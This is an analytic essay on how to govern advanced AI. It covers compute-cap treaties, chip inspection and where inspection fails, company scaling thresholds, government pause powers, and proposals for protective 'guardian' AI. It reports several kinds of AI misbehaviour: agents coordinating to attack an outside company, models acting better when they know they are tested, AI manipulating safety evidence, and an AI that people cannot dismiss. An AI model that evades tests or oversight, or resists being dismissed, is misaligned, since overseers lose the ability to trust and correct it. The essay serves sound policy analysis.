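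Aguirre's remedy distinguishes three properties of AI. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth across tasks, and intelligence is competence at them. He thinks people can manage AI that has one or two of these to a high degree. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaGo is excellent at Go but can do nothing else, and a brilliant general adviser might be safe enough if it only answered questions. The danger comes from systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, because they could replace people outright. Aguirre would prevent such systems from being built and develop "Tool AI" that doesn't combine all three at that level.

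Autonomy is probably the weakest of these barriers. A developer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by letting it run programs and act on the results, and the leading companies have already done so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were general and fairly capable, and they acted without instructions to attack anyone. A rule against combining the three properties would therefore have to restrict products that companies already sell, or rely on limiting intelligence, which is the purpose of limits on compute.

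### What a ban would restrict

The idea of a worldwide compute limit goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' fifteen-article draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, because people have already downloaded many of those models and nobody can take them back.

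Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit compute instead. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the cap would allow at most a hundredth of what leading developers already use.

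Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and he adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The speed limit addresses what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of ordinary quality that runs very fast. Aguirre accepts that a cap this high might still let dangerous human-level systems through, and he would cover those with licensing and strict liability. Under strict liability, developers pay for harm whether or not anyone proves them at fault, but they could escape it by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. Others have proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this ignores the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific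 problems.

To enforce the lower cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. The MIRI draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a registered facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI. Governments would list each chip, update the list every 90 days, and get approval before moving any. Even broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

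The draft would also ban research that makes general AI cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview them and keep track of their jobs. The researchers cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to keep them from selling their skills.

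The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. If evidence pointed to a hidden site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to give inspectors access. But either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the technical body's information and relying on their intelligence agencies to investigate independently.

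Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

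### What inspectors could find and what they could miss

No single method covers every size of cluster, so Scher and colleagues combine several.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Sites with 10,000 or more H100s, from their size, substations and heat | Most clusters of 1,000 or fewer |
| Electricity records | Sites that draw as much power as a town | Small clusters, and a data centre inside a working smelter until someone visits |
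| Sales records | Buyers of chips, including secret government projects that bought through normal channels | Smuggled chips |
| Physical inspection | Whether a suspected building holds chips | Buildings that nobody suspects, and military sites that a government refuses to open |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that need many staff | Projects with a few loyal people |
| Location-tracking software on chips | Chips whose owners install it | Chips whose owners refuse, and states that can break the security |
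| Slow connections between chips | Large-scale training, which needs faster connections than running a model does | Harmful use of a finished model |

Aguirre describes a stronger version of chip tracking. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough signed reply to a station shows that the chip is within a certain distance. The same hardware could restrict which other chips the chip connects to, or make it stop working unless several governments renewed its licence. Aguirre believes that current chips have the features needed for a first version. But Scher and colleagues expect a version that could withstand a hostile state to take two to five years, so they rely on inspectors in the meantime.

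The largest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. Their timetable therefore starts with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, reaches 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, and leaves the smallest until the second year. Mid-sized clusters are the hardest problem. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about twelve days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether investigators could find it. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

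Several legal clusters could also train a model together. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach the limit in about a week if they could share a training run without losing efficiency, and companies continue to publish research on training across distant sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a capable state might disguise the traffic.

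A finished model is harder to control than a training run. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The MIRI draft allows people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. An agreement signed now might therefore have to require monitoring of how people use existing models, which is much more intrusive than limiting training.

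### How a compute cap erodes

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, then after five years a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP could match an earlier run that used 243 (3^5) times as much, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest runs have recently passed.

Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about the same rate from the falling cost of running open models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated a severalfold yearly fall, "possibly even ten times or more". Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about ten, but individual results ranged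 from 2 to 400, and the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for matching a capability that someone else has already reached. Inspectors would have to worry about this case, since a secret project could try to copy a model it knew was possible.

The table applies three of these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, measuring what it buys in the compute needed at the start.

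| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap buys after two years | What it buys after five years | Cap that would hold capability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 10^29 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^32 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The five-year figure in the last row is so large that the trend surely wouldn't last that long. Even the tenfold rate is troubling, because regulators would have to lower the cap by about 17 percent every month to keep up. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower the cap at once, but only for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must agree to keep the change. Either government could restore the old cap by withholding its consent. It would be safer to have the cap fall automatically unless both governments agreed to stop the reduction.

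Lowering the cap would also make it much harder to enforce. Under the current cap, 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach the limit. If the cap fell tenfold each year, preserving that two-year wait would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster to 1.6 chips after one year and 0.16 after two, so even a single H100 would need monitoring. If it fell threefold each year, the same thing would happen in the third year. The cap can therefore last only if the research ban, the most controversial part of the agreement, slows its erosion.

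Some evidence suggests that a ban would slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a cap on training might slow new ideas too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains were much smaller at small scales, perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10^16 FLOP, compared with a headline estimate of 22,000-fold. The cap is a hundred million times higher than that scale, so the result is better evidence that progress would be slow on home computers than in a hidden data centre.

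However, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Loss also falls when developers use more compute, so this does not mean the erosion rate rose sevenfold. It is still a reason not to base a cap on averages from earlier years.

### Costs, power and a faster breakout

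If advanced AI would have cured major diseases, a halt lasting decades could lead to many preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up benefits, but they would keep existing AI in use and allow exceptions for medicine, even above the cap. Aguirre thinks Tool AI could provide almost everything people want. That seems optimistic, because the hardest medical research may need AI that is general, highly capable and able to work alone for long periods, and he would forbid that combination.

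How long a halt could be justified depends on the level of risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and would otherwise prevent every death from then on. Going ahead would then kill 800 million people on average. About 60 million people die each year, so a halt that removed the whole risk would save more lives than it lost only if it lasted less than about 13 years, counting only people alive today. A 10 percent risk alone therefore does not justify a halt of several decades. The case for one depends on a higher estimate of the risk, a less optimistic assumption about medicine (the one used here is very generous to AI), or concern for future generations, which would favour a much longer halt.

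Critics also worry about the power of the officials enforcing the ban, who would track chips, watch researchers and decide which ideas people may study. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because control of an aligned superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. They also propose narrow legal powers and multilateral checks. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and controllable. But although the agreement might make people outside the United States and China safer, it would give them almost no say, because those two countries could amend it between themselves while others could only make recommendations.

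The breakout objection is that chips and ideas could accumulate for years during a halt, so whoever broke the agreement would move faster than anyone could have before it. OpenAI may be a small example. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to two years of stalled pretraining, after which the company applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If that is right, a much longer pause could end in a much larger jump.

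The MIRI draft would limit the stockpile by capping chip production and banning the research. Destroying existing chips and factories would be safer, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but it would also end the permitted uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection. They also mention a compromise in which China and the United States install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. These measures help only while the agreement is in force and governments can find the chips, so a halt that collapsed could leave people worse off than a slower but steadier approach.

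### What the case assumes

The argument for stopping depends on these assumptions:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape human control, and nobody will solve that problem in time without a halt.
2. Dangerous AI will go on needing large amounts of training compute. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress and new, cheaper methods almost impossible to reverse.
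3. Governments can find nearly all large chip clusters, including smuggled and military ones, and chip production will stay in a few places.
4. Governments can hold back research as well as hardware, even though a few people with ordinary computers might find a cheaper method.
5. The halt begins before anyone has a model that can automate AI research, because rivals could never be sure that every copy was gone.
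6. The United States and China both want the halt, and can bring in or restrain everyone else.
7. Researchers can make progress on alignment without building more capable systems, and can recognise when it is safe to continue.
8. The enforcers do not use their powers for other ends, and they give those powers up when the reason for them has passed.

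## The case for going on in steps, with a check at each threshold

Developers could approach advanced AI in steps, as long as they had to show each step was safe before taking the next. People who favour this course share many of the worries behind a halt, but they think researchers learn most about dangerous systems by studying slightly less dangerous ones. Researchers can look for deception or sabotage in an existing model and fix what they find while people can still contain the model. During a long halt, they would have only old models to study. This course might also bring new medicines sooner than a halt would.

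Drug companies do something similar when they try a medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Going in steps also doesn't remove Yudkowsky and Soares's one-attempt problem, since a model could pass every smaller test and still fail the last one. The approach is therefore most convincing for the research thresholds, where people who discovered a failure could probably still do something about it.

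### What a check consists of

A working check needs a threshold, meaning an ability that would make existing protections inadequate, and a test that shows whether a model has that ability. If it does, the company must have a stronger protection ready. The check also needs someone to judge whether that protection is good enough, and a consequence if it isn't, because otherwise the check only measures what the model can do.

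The AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard it is to write even the first part. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company would meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. "Dramatic acceleration" would also meet the threshold. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

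"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9-fold increase in compute. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve roughly that in a single year to double its rate. Doubling its researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

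In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. The change makes sense for the company's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, because a steady rate suggests that other difficulties are cancelling out AI's help. But employees can lose touch with their company's research at any speed. If AI gradually took over 90 percent of the work while the rate of progress stayed level, the staff might no longer notice a serious problem, and Anthropic could still be below its threshold.

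At the threshold, the company plans to start ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. Researchers would assess the models' alignment, partly by examining their inner workings. An internal team would have to find more ways round the safeguards than all the company's paid outside testers combined.

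The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protections are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so the two decision-makers couldn't easily hide a weak argument from their staff.

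The weakest part is the consequence of failing a check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Its current commitments are narrower. The company will delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors at this level have made such a case and its own protections are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one competitor has weak protections. Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

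### How the other companies draw the line

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar checks with different thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | Required protection | Who decides | If the protection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
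| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Stronger security, full logs, alignment assessments and better internal testing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay in two competitive situations, otherwise at the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, "High" level | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security controls | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Leadership withholds approval until the controls are in place |
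| OpenAI, "Critical" level | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Standards that OpenAI had yet to write | The same | OpenAI halts further development |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Tighter security and a reviewed safety case | A corporate governance body | No release or large-scale internal use until that body accepts the case |

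OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of these consequences, but its threshold is the furthest away. A company that improved its models four times as fast as in 2024 would be well past the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold, but it would not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level on speed alone. Google DeepMind's check covers large-scale internal use, which matters because a model can transform a company's research before any customer sees it.

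In all three companies, the people who judge the safety case work for the business that wants to proceed. They know the systems best, and a quick internal decision may be safer than a slow external one. But outsiders have little reason to accept the evidence just because the company finds it convincing.

### What governments could add

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose that governments take over part of this work. They want policymakers to see how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society for its effects.

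The first of these is essentially reporting. Companies would give governments and outside auditors standard figures on how much research AI does and how quickly algorithms improve. They would also report what slows their progress and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. A regulator would also need to know who decides to give AI a larger part in research, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators might test a model before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company as nuclear inspectors do at power stations. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding such evaluators.

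Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider constraining an explosion by limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Under Anthropic's arithmetic, for example, a regulator might allow a 9-fold effective increase each year. A company whose AI could achieve an 81-fold increase would then have to spread it over two years. Unlike a fixed compute cap, such a limit would count gains from better algorithms as well as from extra chips. But it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, while estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that a company could choose the figure that suited it.

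A slower pace would be most useful where defences depend on physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject each vaccine dose. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same fast tools as attackers, so slowing down might achieve less.

Chan and colleagues also propose running some tests and uses of AI researchers in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. The need for this was clear in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a security evaluation, coordinated with one another and attacked an outside company. Chan and colleagues also note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Isolation makes a test less dangerous, but it may also make the results less informative, because testers can't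 see how a model would use the internet when it has no access.

The same proposals include ways to pause a particular AI research job. A government, the company and the data centre's operator would agree in advance on how to identify the job and who could stop it. Pausing one job would be far less disruptive than shutting down a building whose other computers might be handling a hospital's records. It would also let someone outside the AI company stop the work. But the operator would need to be able to identify each job, and a company could hide one by labelling it as something else.

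Governments would prepare these measures now and activate them as evidence appeared. In the meantime they could run war games, share incident reports with other countries, and write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the new powers. A badly written rule might let officials slow every company except a favoured one, creating the concentration of power that the checks are supposed to prevent. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying the same published limit to every company above a certain size.

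*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, extends the approach to a staged slowdown. Chan and colleagues cite it on international agreements, how to verify them, and how countries might deter one another from rapidly expanding automated AI research. Unlike a halt, a staged slowdown lets researchers keep working on new models and lets each side test the other's good faith before accepting tighter limits. But it needs much of the same chip monitoring as a halt, and officials would have to make a contested decision at every stage instead of one large decision at the start.

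### Duties to report and powers to stop

American law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report a critical incident within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

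Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but those audits do not begin until 2028. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which figures to report. A government could therefore remain unsure how close a developer was to automating its research, even if that developer complied fully.

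Federal auditing is closer, but it rests on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

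The federal government has already shown that it can act quickly to stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But the episode is a poor model for a check that companies could prepare for, because Congress did not write export controls to judge whether an AI system is safe, and developers cannot learn from them what evidence would satisfy the government.

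Three proposals in Congress would give the government a more regular power to block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would also establish a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None was law as of 4 December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards that developers had to meet.
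- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Chan and colleagues propose. An approval rule that applied only at release would leave a company free to use a dangerous model in its own research for months, and the first thresholds lie in that research. Evaluators inside the company would have a chance to notice this.

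Anthropic also writes in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft that Politico obtained would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

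That test suits a model that could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, but it is less suited to automated research. The model doing the research may never cause harm itself. The danger could come from one of its successors, so an official would have to prove a chain of events that had barely begun.

### How the checks have worked so far

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published in May, shows what an outside reader can find. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not support it.

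Much of the case relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

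The argument was wrong but did no harm, because Opus 4.6 was apparently well short of the threshold. By summer the margin was much smaller. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

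The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of AI progress. Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on the baseline. An independent analysis reported by AP (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company's policy compares its progress with a world in which AI had given no significant help. Nobody can observe that world, so reasonable people can disagree about the threshold even with the same data.

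Anthropic's position then changed quickly, as shown by three versions of its stock market prospectus that Zinner quotes. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to recognise one in time, and that it might "imminently" meet the research threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

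In its 9 November report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Under the policy, however, Anthropic must obtain an external review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. It is unclear whether that duty applies yet if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

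Some restraint has followed. The 2 November filing stated that Anthropic had no plan to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. The company was also considering policy changes to preserve human control, but by 2 December it had not published a new version of the policy.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of its planned protections, an internal testing system, on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing it with the work of outside testers between April and September. The system looks for ways around the filters that keep Claude from helping people make biological weapons. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help employees follow what AI is doing in their own laboratory.

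On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the most substantial step to have followed any of the checks, and the written policy did not clearly require it. A pause in general release protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does not by itself prevent the company from using that model to build the next one.

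Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to do this in November, but the public would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on every developer to make the same choice every time.

### What has to be true for the checks to work

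A company must be able to see a threshold before crossing it. Benchmarks give late warning, because the research that produced a new model is over by the time the model scores well. Anthropic's decision to act on forecasts addresses this problem, and other companies would do well to copy it. But forecasts are easier to distort than results, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's. Zinner notes that the material Anthropic prevented METR from publishing included forecasts for future models.

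The test must also measure the right thing. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

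Automated research makes testing even harder, because AI may produce much of the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic sensibly recommends that developers at this threshold consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence, but this is difficult to do. Huamani reported that the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. People could check only a small part of that much work, and they would have to choose that part well or trust other AI systems to choose it.

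Somebody must be able to refuse to continue and enforce that refusal. At Anthropic the chief executive has that power, but also has strong reasons not to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A chief executive who refused to continue would give up what the company had told investors it needed. An outside regulator would not face that conflict, though it might face political pressure from people who did not want their country to fall behind another.

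Finally, there must be time to act on the answer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks external reviewers to respond within 30 days. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. At twice the normal rate of progress, six months between reports would contain a year of normal progress, the reviewers' 30 days would contain two months, and the Act's 18 months would contain three years. At ten times the normal rate, six months would contain five years of normal progress, and a government that had not already written its order to pause a research job would have to draft it while the job ran.

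## The case for building AI that protects people

Checks at each threshold need people who can judge the evidence and enforce a decision not to proceed. If AI comes to exceed humans at both, lasting protection might have to come from AI itself. A ban or other law protects people only if someone can stop whoever breaks it. People could not stop a hostile superintelligence, but another superintelligence might. Geoffrey Hinton has called for a ban, but he expects someone to build superintelligence anyway because AI is so useful. He said of AI systems that care about people, "It's only those AIs that are going to protect us from rogue AIs," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* (2026).

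A machine could protect people because it wants to or because its design binds it to. The difference matters when something happens that nobody planned for. A system bound only by rules may look for an action they don't forbid, as companies look for gaps in tax law. A system that wants people to do well would avoid harming them even where no rule forbade it, but it might also overrule them for their own good. I. J. Good asked only that his machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, whereas a guardian has to keep protecting people after they have lost control of it.

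Supporters also have reason to think the protection would last, because a system that cares about people can foresee that they would suffer if it stopped caring, and so has a motive to keep caring. Hinton made this argument in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. But a system with slightly wrong aims would also have a motive to keep them, so its makers need to get the aims right before it is powerful enough to defend them.

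### Five designs for a guardian

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious design, a superintelligence that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act on the wishes that people would then share. The paper introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands him box A follows his instruction without helping him.

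Three quantities limit what the AI may do. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wishes become as the AI extrapolates them, muddle is how much those wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three count more heavily against doing something than against preventing something. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI asks a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing.

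The bias towards "no" matters a great deal to unmodified humans because a Fred who knows more and thinks faster is an enhanced Fred. He might wish the real Fred enhanced too, for reasons the real Fred could not follow. Yudkowsky would require far more certainty before acting on that wish than before heeding a warning from the enhanced Fred. He thought a person helping a friend should stop once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he did not hold a superintelligence to that rule.

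In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky calls the scheme much too hard for anyone's first AI. Even the rule for combining people's wishes can go badly wrong. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the AI settles disagreements by bargaining, and a randomly chosen person takes charge when bargaining fails, the expected value of that fallback for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off with nothing, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw in one proposed bargaining rule, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was enough to reject the rule.

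The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a machine that would keep the world stable while people decided what to do. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies and work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. Goertzel's later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents this as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters could arise, since people would have chosen to delay the singularity.

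Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of a fully friendly superintelligence, according to a summary on the forum site GreaterWrong. Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build, because its designers could write explicit goals into it. He conceded that this would be harder if they understood little about how the system worked inside. Today's developers are in that position because they train models instead of writing goals into them, which makes the objection stronger now than when Goertzel answered it.

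Hinton proposes giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Entrepreneur reported that he admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct. TechCentral.ie quoted him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to dismiss the AI would be good if a reckless owner wanted to do so, but very bad if the AI had the wrong idea of what was good for people. Most babies also grow up and leave their mother's care, whereas one of Hinton's slides described an AI that wants humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that people would stay in its care permanently.

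AI companies already use a more ordinary method. They write down how a model should behave and train it to match. Anthropic's constitution explains how Claude should act and why. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with the first as the foundation. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is therefore moving partly from constraining its models towards shaping their values. Outsiders can read these documents and object to them, but the companies can rewrite them, and an AI that perfectly obeyed its customers might still leave most people with little influence.

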